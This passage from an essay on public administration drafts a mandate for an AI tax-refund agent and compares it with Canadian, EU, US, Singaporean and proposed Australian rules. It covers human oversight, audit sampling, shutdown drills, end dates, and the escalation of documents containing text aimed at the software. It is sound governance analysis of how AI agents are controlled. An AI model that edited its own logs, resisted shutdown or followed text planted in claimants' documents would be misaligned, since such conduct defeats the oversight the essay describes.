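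That procedure can be cheap. The office runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past claims, and officials read only the claims on which they differ. Suppose there are 300 of these, one of the two versions is right each time, and the old one is right in 180 cases and the new one in 120. Reading them takes 50 hours at 10 minutes each, against about 1,700 hours for the whole set. The new version makes 60 more mistakes in 10,000 claims, which would be 12,000 more a year. To see whether that could be luck, let b be the number of disagreements in which the old version is right and c the number in which the new one is. If the versions were equally good and the disagreements independent, then

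z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

would usually lie between −2 and 2. Here it is 60/√300, or about 3.5, so the new version is almost certainly worse.

If the numbers were reversed, the new version would be better overall, but it would still get 120 claims wrong that the old one got right, or 24,000 a year. If most of those came from people who had worked abroad, the Director should send that group's claims to officials until the vendor or her own staff have dealt with the problem. The comparison misses any mistake that both versions make, so it cannot replace the weekly checks.

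### The clauses on ending the mandate

The refund agent's mandate could deal with end dates, changes and shutdown like this:

> This mandate ends 12 months after the minister signs it. The minister may renew it once the Director has published the year's error rates, the results of objections and the outcome of every shutdown drill. If the minister does not renew it, the agent's accounts close on the night it ends and officials decide the claims. The mandate covers one dated version of the model at one effort setting, with the tools, data and tasks listed in an annex. The agent may not run with a different model, setting, tool or source of data until the Director has compared the changed version with the approved one on 10,000 past claims, officials have read every claim on which the two differ, and the Director has published the result. She may return to the last approved version at any time.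 A new task also needs parliament's approval. The vendor must give six months' notice before it withdraws a version. Twice a year, on a day the audit office chooses without warning, the Director stops the agent and officials decide claims by hand. The Director's office must keep enough practised officials to decide a third of all claims within a week of a shutdown, and all of them within six months. A practised official is one who has decided at least 80 claims in the past year without seeing the agent's opinion.

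At 15 minutes a claim, a third of the work takes about 105 officials. The office may already employ that many. If 35% of claims exceed the agent's €750 limit, as in the earlier calculation, officials decide 700,000 claims a year, which takes about 110 people. Doing all the work without the agent would take about 200 more, who could come from other parts of the tax office. Three days' practice a year for each of them would take less staff time than three full-time posts provide, although a small country may not have 200 such people to train.

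If the office's capacity rose steadily from a third to full over six months, the queue would reach about 330,000 claims, or two months' work. That would be a serious failure of service, and the government would have to warn people about it. But being able to return the work to the office, even with that delay, makes a threat to dismiss the vendor credible.

The drills are less disruptive. On a drill day, 110 officials working seven hours could decide about 3,100 of the 5,500 claims that arrive, and the agent could clear the rest the next morning. The audit office should record how long it took to stop payments and whether any went out afterwards. Drills also keep officials in practice. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because it feared that constant use of autopilot was eroding their skills.

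Ministers will be tempted to sign the annual renewal without reading the Director's figures, as Congress did with powers it had once thought temporary. Parliament's vote every four years is a stronger check. The enabling law should lapse about a year after a general election, because if it lapsed just before an election, the outgoing majority could renew it for most of the next parliament's term.

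## A complete mandate, compared with the rules in force

The clauses drafted so far fit into a two- or three-page document that a minister can sign and a member of parliament can read. The table arranges them by part and gives the theory or case that makes each one necessary.

| Part | Text of the mandate | What demands it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | The Director of Refunds answers to the minister for every decision of the refund agent. She may stop it or replace any of its decisions at any time. A named deputy has the same powers in her absence. If nobody holds either post, the agent stops. | Strøm's chain, which must end with someone a minister can dismiss |
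| Enabling provision | The section of the tax act that lets the Director use an AI system to decide claims under sections 40 to 52. It lapses after four years unless parliament renews it. | *Pintarich*, where a letter was not a decision because no official had reached one |
| Purpose | To pay people the refunds the Act gives them, correctly and within ten days. Reducing the amount paid out is not a purpose. If after a year the agent is slower or less accurate than the clerks were, the minister may not renew the mandate. | Robodebt, which began as a budget measure |
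| Permitted and forbidden acts | The agent may pay claims for work expenses of up to €750 in full, and €3 million a day in total. It may refuse a claim only if a tax register shows that the claimant does not qualify. It may not pay part of a claim, change bank details, impose penalties, decide objections, reopen paid claims or edit its own instructions or logs. It keeps nothing from one claim when it opens the next. | Holmström's cap on a biased delegate |
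| Rule for gaps | The agent acts where the Act and the published rules give an answer. Where they give none, or two that conflict, an official decides. | Grossman and Hart on who decides what a contract leaves open |
| Escalation | The agent passes on every claim it may not settle and every document with text aimed at the software. After 200 refusals on one ground in a week, it passes on the rest until the Director approves the ground. Officials read the claimant's documents before the agent's opinion. | Aghion and Tirole on real authority |
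| Reasons and notice | A refusal letter names the Director, says that an AI agent decided, and gives the ground, the rule, the fact relied on and the evidence that would change the result. The claimant may object by letter or telephone within three months. An official decides afresh within 30 days. | *Chenery*, and the Arkansas care cuts that nobody could explain |
| Audit and complaints | Each week officials decide 180 claims without seeing the agent's decisions, and the audit office adds 20 files with known mistakes. When a tribunal rejects a ground, the agent stops using it that day. Within 60 days the Director appeals or reopens earlier refusals on that ground. | McCubbins and Schwartz's patrols and alarms, and the rulings that Robodebt's managers ignored |
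| Vendors and sub-agents | A public annex lists the vendor's restrictions. The vendor reports faults within 24 hours. Helper agents receive only permissions the refund agent holds, share its limits and may not decide claims. | *Meroni*, and Hardy's confused deputy |
| End date and shutdown | The mandate ends after 12 months and covers one version of the model. Twice a year, without warning, the Director stops the agent and officials do its work. The office keeps enough practised officials to decide a third of all claims within a week, and all of them within six months. Objections and logs outlast the mandate. | The competence-control dilemma |

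The mandate's statement of purpose is new. It makes clear to the agent, the staff and the courts that a cheaper result is not a better one. The vendor's contract should match that purpose and not pay the vendor more when the agent refuses more.

The agent keeps nothing between claims because something it read in one taxpayer's letter could otherwise affect the next taxpayer's refund. Arora and colleagues set a similar rule for their hospital agent, which may not keep information that identifies a patient after the episode of care without authorisation. The tax agent stops when nobody holds the Director's post because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends that agents pause when their owner leaves, unless someone else has expressly taken over. Objections must remain possible after the mandate ends, since a claimant whom the agent refuses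 on the last day still has three months to object.

### Whom the instruments bind

Several governments have rules that cover part of what a complete mandate would, but the Canadian rules would not apply to a refund agent, and the main duties in the European rules probably would not either.

The oldest of the rules compared here is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. It makes a senior official in each department responsible for complying with it. It sorts systems into four impact levels, from those whose decisions have brief, reversible effects to those whose decisions have irreversible ones. A machine may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing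 and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The comparison below uses the directive's 2023 wording.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because its own statute excludes it, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive also leaves out systems that only automate calculations. A department running a scheme like Robodebt could have argued that dividing by 26 is a calculation, although Robodebt used the result in place of an official's judgment about what somebody had earned.

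The EU AI Act puts duties on public bodies that use "high-risk" AI systems. They must give trained people the authority to oversee the system, and they must monitor it, keep its logs and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. They must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as deciding on benefits, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions on "essential public assistance benefits and services", which probably doesn't cover refunds of overpaid tax. European tax offices would still have to comply with the data protection rules on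 automated decisions.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The refund agent would qualify. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who run it and offer a human review to those it harms. They had a year to comply and must stop using any noncompliant system, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that also required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions.

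Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the others, it is specifically about AI agents. It is voluntary and addresses organisations in general, so it contains little about public power.

Australia has no comparable law yet. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill that would set a single standard for the whole government, according to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). In her second-reading speech, reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), she said the government had accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations for a legal framework and a monitoring body but had implemented neither. The government is now moving to regulate too, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.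 From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations subject to the Privacy Act to be more open about automated decisions, as Cowell Clarke's *What the New Obligations Surrounding Automated Decision-Making Mean for APP Entities* explains.

Chaney's main example is aged care, where a human assessor examines an older person and enters the findings into a program that sets the level of support. According to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the paper on which she based the bill, neither the assessor nor a reviewer could override the result. A reviewer could only reassess the person and put the new findings into the same program, and that could take up to 90 days. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed changes, but by Chaney's account only to results that are "clearly incorrect". These people had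 a formal right to review and a human in the process, but neither helped because nobody involved had the power to change the result.

### The instruments against the mandate

The table compares the instruments with the ten parts of the mandate. Chaney's column combines her summary of the bill with the paper behind it.

| Part | Chaney's proposal | Canada's directive | EU AI Act | US memorandum | Singapore's framework |
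|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Bill, not yet law | Binds departments, but not the tax agency | Law, with these duties postponed | Binds agencies, with waivers | Voluntary |
| Responsible officer | Requires one for high-risk uses | Requires a senior official | Requires trained overseers, not one answerable official | Requires an official to accept the risk | Advises clear responsibilities |
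| Enabling provision | Leaves to other Acts | Requires legal advice only | Leaves to other law | Leaves to existing law | Ignores |
| Purpose | Leaves open | Requires reports on whether the system meets its objectives | Requires a description in the rights assessment | Requires a stated purpose and expected benefit | Advises choosing suitable tasks |
| Permitted and forbidden acts | Leaves to a risk assessment | Bars final decisions by machine at the higher levels | Requires use within the provider's instructions | Leaves open | Advises limits on tools and data |
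| Rule for gaps | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Leaves open |
| Escalation | Requires human checks and override for high-risk uses | Requires human involvement at the higher levels | Requires people able to intervene | Requires human oversight | Advises human approval for significant actions |
| Reasons and notice | Requires both | Requires both, in more detail at the higher levels | Requires notice, and an explanation on request | Leaves notice open | Advises telling users about the agent |
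| Audit and complaints | Requires monitoring, quick review and an independent overseer | Requires monitoring and information on how to challenge a decision | Requires monitoring, logs and incident reports | Requires monitoring and human review | Advises testing and monitoring |
| Vendors and sub-agents | Ignores | Requires access to vendors' software; ignores sub-agents | Divides duties between provider and user; ignores sub-agents | Leaves vendors to procurement rules; ignores sub-agents | Advises on both |
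| End date and shutdown | Ignores | Requires reviews, and continuity plans at the higher levels; no end date | Requires suspension if the system presents a risk; no end date | Requires agencies to stop uses that do not comply; no end date | Advises a way to take agents offline; no end date |

They agree most on human oversight and monitoring, but even there a rule can be too weak. Under the EU Act, public bodies must keep a system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. British benefit appeals took 37 weeks on average this spring, so an agency with the same delays could delete the logs before the hearing.

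Canada requires departments to hold every released version of a vendor's software and to keep the right to test it or let outsiders audit it. That works for programs a department installs, but vendors of the most capable language models usually run them on their own servers and do not hand over copies, so a Canadian department that wants such a model may find the duty hard to meet. Vendors also disclose little unless asked. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents, of which 25 had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing. The closest American rule on vendors' own restrictions is a separate memorandum of December 2025, under which agencies ask companies that sell them language models for their acceptable use policies.

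Canada's rules on changes to a system come close to those in the refund agent's mandate. According to Canada's guide on scope, a department must check again that a system complies if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to different people or uses it for another service. Security patches and minor retraining do not require a new check. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, would also require departments to record complaints and every human override of the system, and to act on what they find. The amendments would remove the duty to plan for times when the system is unavailable. Departments may have that duty under other policies, but a manager who reads only the directive would no longer see it.

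Chaney's paper proposes publishing how each system works, including its weights. This is a good rule for a formula that adds up points for frailty and living alone, but a language model has billions of weights, which its vendor will seldom publish and no claimant could interpret. The paper also accepts that AI tools unable to explain their decisions meaningfully may be unlawful. If a court agreed, the refund agent could still refuse claims because of a register entry, but the government could not safely give it harder decisions.

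### The cost of a mandate

The refund agent would be worth the trouble, though the ten parts could put an agency off using it. Deciding the larger claims, hearing objections, checking samples and keeping the reserve in practice would take about 140 people, compared with the 310 clerks who would otherwise do the work. This comparison leaves out the cost of engineers, lawyers and computing.

A small agency would do worse. Suppose a fisheries office decides 20,000 licence applications a year at 15 minutes each, which takes about 5,000 hours, or three clerks' time. An office with fewer decisions needs almost as large a sample for its weekly checks, so these would take about 1,700 hours a year, a third of the time the agent could save. The office would probably give up the agent or skip the checks. Several small offices could share an agent and a team of reviewers, and the Canadian guide on agents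 recommends shared approaches for this sort of reason. If sharing is impossible, it may well be right to keep the three clerks.

The worse danger is that officials fill in the mandate without thinking. Australia's experience suggests that making rules easy to follow does not prevent this. Its Ombudsman has published a guide to automated decisions since 2007, but compliance is voluntary, and Chaney could not establish whether any agency follows it. She also cites research suggesting that some agencies do not comply with the government's mandatory AI policy. In January the privacy regulator examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions, and iTnews reports that it found a lack of transparency. Publishing a paragraph on a website takes little effort, so the burden of compliance cannot be the whole explanation. Agencies also neglect rules when nobody checks, which is why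 Chaney counts independent oversight among her most important requirements.

The wording of the form matters too. People can easily answer yes to "Is there human oversight?" without much thought. Asking what share of the planted mistakes reviewers caught last month, or how many minutes the last shutdown took, makes a thoughtless answer harder, particularly if the audit office has its own figures.

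The usual reply to the cost objection is that requirements can rise with the stakes. Canada, for example, requires no special approval at the lower two of its four levels, approval from the head of the department at the third, and approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at the fourth. Chaney would also drop the right of review for some low-risk uses, because she accepts that a large number of reviews could burden the government.

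The reliability of such a scale depends on who assigns the level. In Canada, the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system and has an incentive to avoid level III. The results are public, and according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, adopting the required safeguards does not lower a system's level. Both features help, but an audit office should also be able to change the level.

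The levels also describe how a decision affects the person concerned and how long the effect lasts. Wrongly refusing a €400 refund does modest, reversible harm, so a refund agent would probably be rated level I or II, even though a single fault could affect thousands of people in a week. A scale for AI agents should consider the number of decisions as well as the harm from each.

Many voters would object to an agent making decisions without human oversight at any scale. Nearly 85% of the 761 people who answered Chaney's constituency survey wanted human oversight of all automated decisions, including simple ones. The respondents chose to take part and probably cared more than most, so the result is weak evidence of what Australians in general think. Still, a minister who lets an agent decide 5,500 claims a day should expect to explain why an official does not check each one.

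### A mandate for a booking agent

An agent that only books appointments at the tax office is a good test of whether the requirements can shrink. The Canadian guide on agents describes four degrees of autonomy for scheduling a meeting. At the first, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second it drafts an invitation for approval, and at the third it books the meeting, logs what it did and notifies the user. At the fourth it watches for changes and reschedules within limits, passing exceptions to a person. The tax office needs only the third, for which this might be enough:

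> The head of the enquiry desk is responsible for the booking agent and may switch it off at any time. The agent may offer free appointments, book the one a caller chooses, and move or cancel it when the caller asks. It may not open tax files, decide who gets priority or move an appointment on its own initiative. It puts callers through to a person if they mention a deadline, want to object to a decision or ask for anything other than an appointment. It tells every caller that it is an AI agent and gives the desk's telephone number. The office keeps a log that the agent cannot change, and staff check 50 bookings each month. The vendor reports any leak of callers' details within 24 hours. The mandate ends after three years. If the agent stops, callers ring the desk, which stays open throughout.

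This mandate leaves out the special section in the tax act, the refusal letters, the comparison on 10,000 past claims and the reserve of officials. The agent decides nothing about anyone's rights, so it should not need them. The mandate still includes the officer, the forbidden acts, the log, the end date and the way to stop the agent, which take perhaps a day to write and a few hours a month to apply.

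Most of the risk comes from the phrase about deadlines. Suppose a claimant has three months to object and wants to do so in person, and the agent offers her the first free appointment, which is 14 weeks away. The agent has booked correctly, but by the time of the appointment she has lost her right to object. Some offices, such as those that register asylum seekers, can be reached only by appointment, so an agent that gives out the appointments controls access to everything the office provides. An agency therefore has to grade a booking agent by what the appointment is for.

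The office may not need an agent. Arora and colleagues apply their tests to a proposed agent that reviews changes to computer code, and reject it because simpler software would do the job. Similarly, an ordinary booking page would serve most taxpayers. The agent is worth having only if many callers cannot use the page or do not know which desk they need.

### The parts that no instrument covers

No instrument in the comparison contains the enabling provision. The omission is mostly a sensible choice. A directive that the Canadian executive issues to itself cannot grant a power that parliament withheld, and the EU leaves it to national law to say which authority may decide a tax claim. Germany's section 35a, the Austrian bill and the Australian drafting notes deal with that question. But a department in a country with no such rule could comply fully with the American memorandum and still have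 no legal authority for its agent's decisions.

None of the five instruments has a rule for cases where the law gives no answer, and this is a defect. Four were written with scoring and sorting systems in mind, which do not have to interpret instructions in ordinary language. Singapore's framework was written for agents, but it calls for human approval only of risky actions, and a refusal in a case the law never considered may not look risky. The Canadian guide comes closest by suggesting that an agent escalate ambiguous or borderline files, but this is advice, not a rule. A sentence in any of the five requiring an official to decide cases the law does not answer would be enough.

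None of them sets an end date either. An expired mandate requires someone to act, which a review does not. Governments writing rules for themselves probably prefer continuity, though, and they can say that regular reviews serve the same purpose. An end date would cause the booking agent almost no difficulty, so it is hard to see why a benefits agent should not have one.

The instruments also omit what an agency must do after it loses a case. Chaney's proposal, a response to Robodebt, would give people a quick internal review, an outside tribunal able to remake the decision, and an independent overseer. But a Robodebt victim's win at a tribunal helped nobody else, and nothing in Chaney's summary or paper would oblige a department to apply a ruling to similar cases. The overseer might notice if a department failed to do so, but the law itself should include a duty to stop and reopen similar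 cases. This omission seems the worst, and the duty would place very little burden on an honest agency.

A government-wide rule can reasonably omit a fixed number of reserve staff, since any single number would be wrong for most agencies, but it should require each agency to state its own. The Canadian guide warns that staff lose skills when they hand decisions to agents, and suggests that experts sometimes do the work by hand for comparison. A department can follow that advice with three experts and still be unable to take over the agent's work.

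General law may fill part of this gap. Blycha and colleagues argue that, under negligence law, a responsible official could not now authorise an AI agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority, because published incidents have made the harm foreseeable. If courts accept this argument, agencies in many countries already have a legal duty to maintain a shutdown procedure. Courts would probably confirm this duty only after an agency had failed to stop an agent in time.
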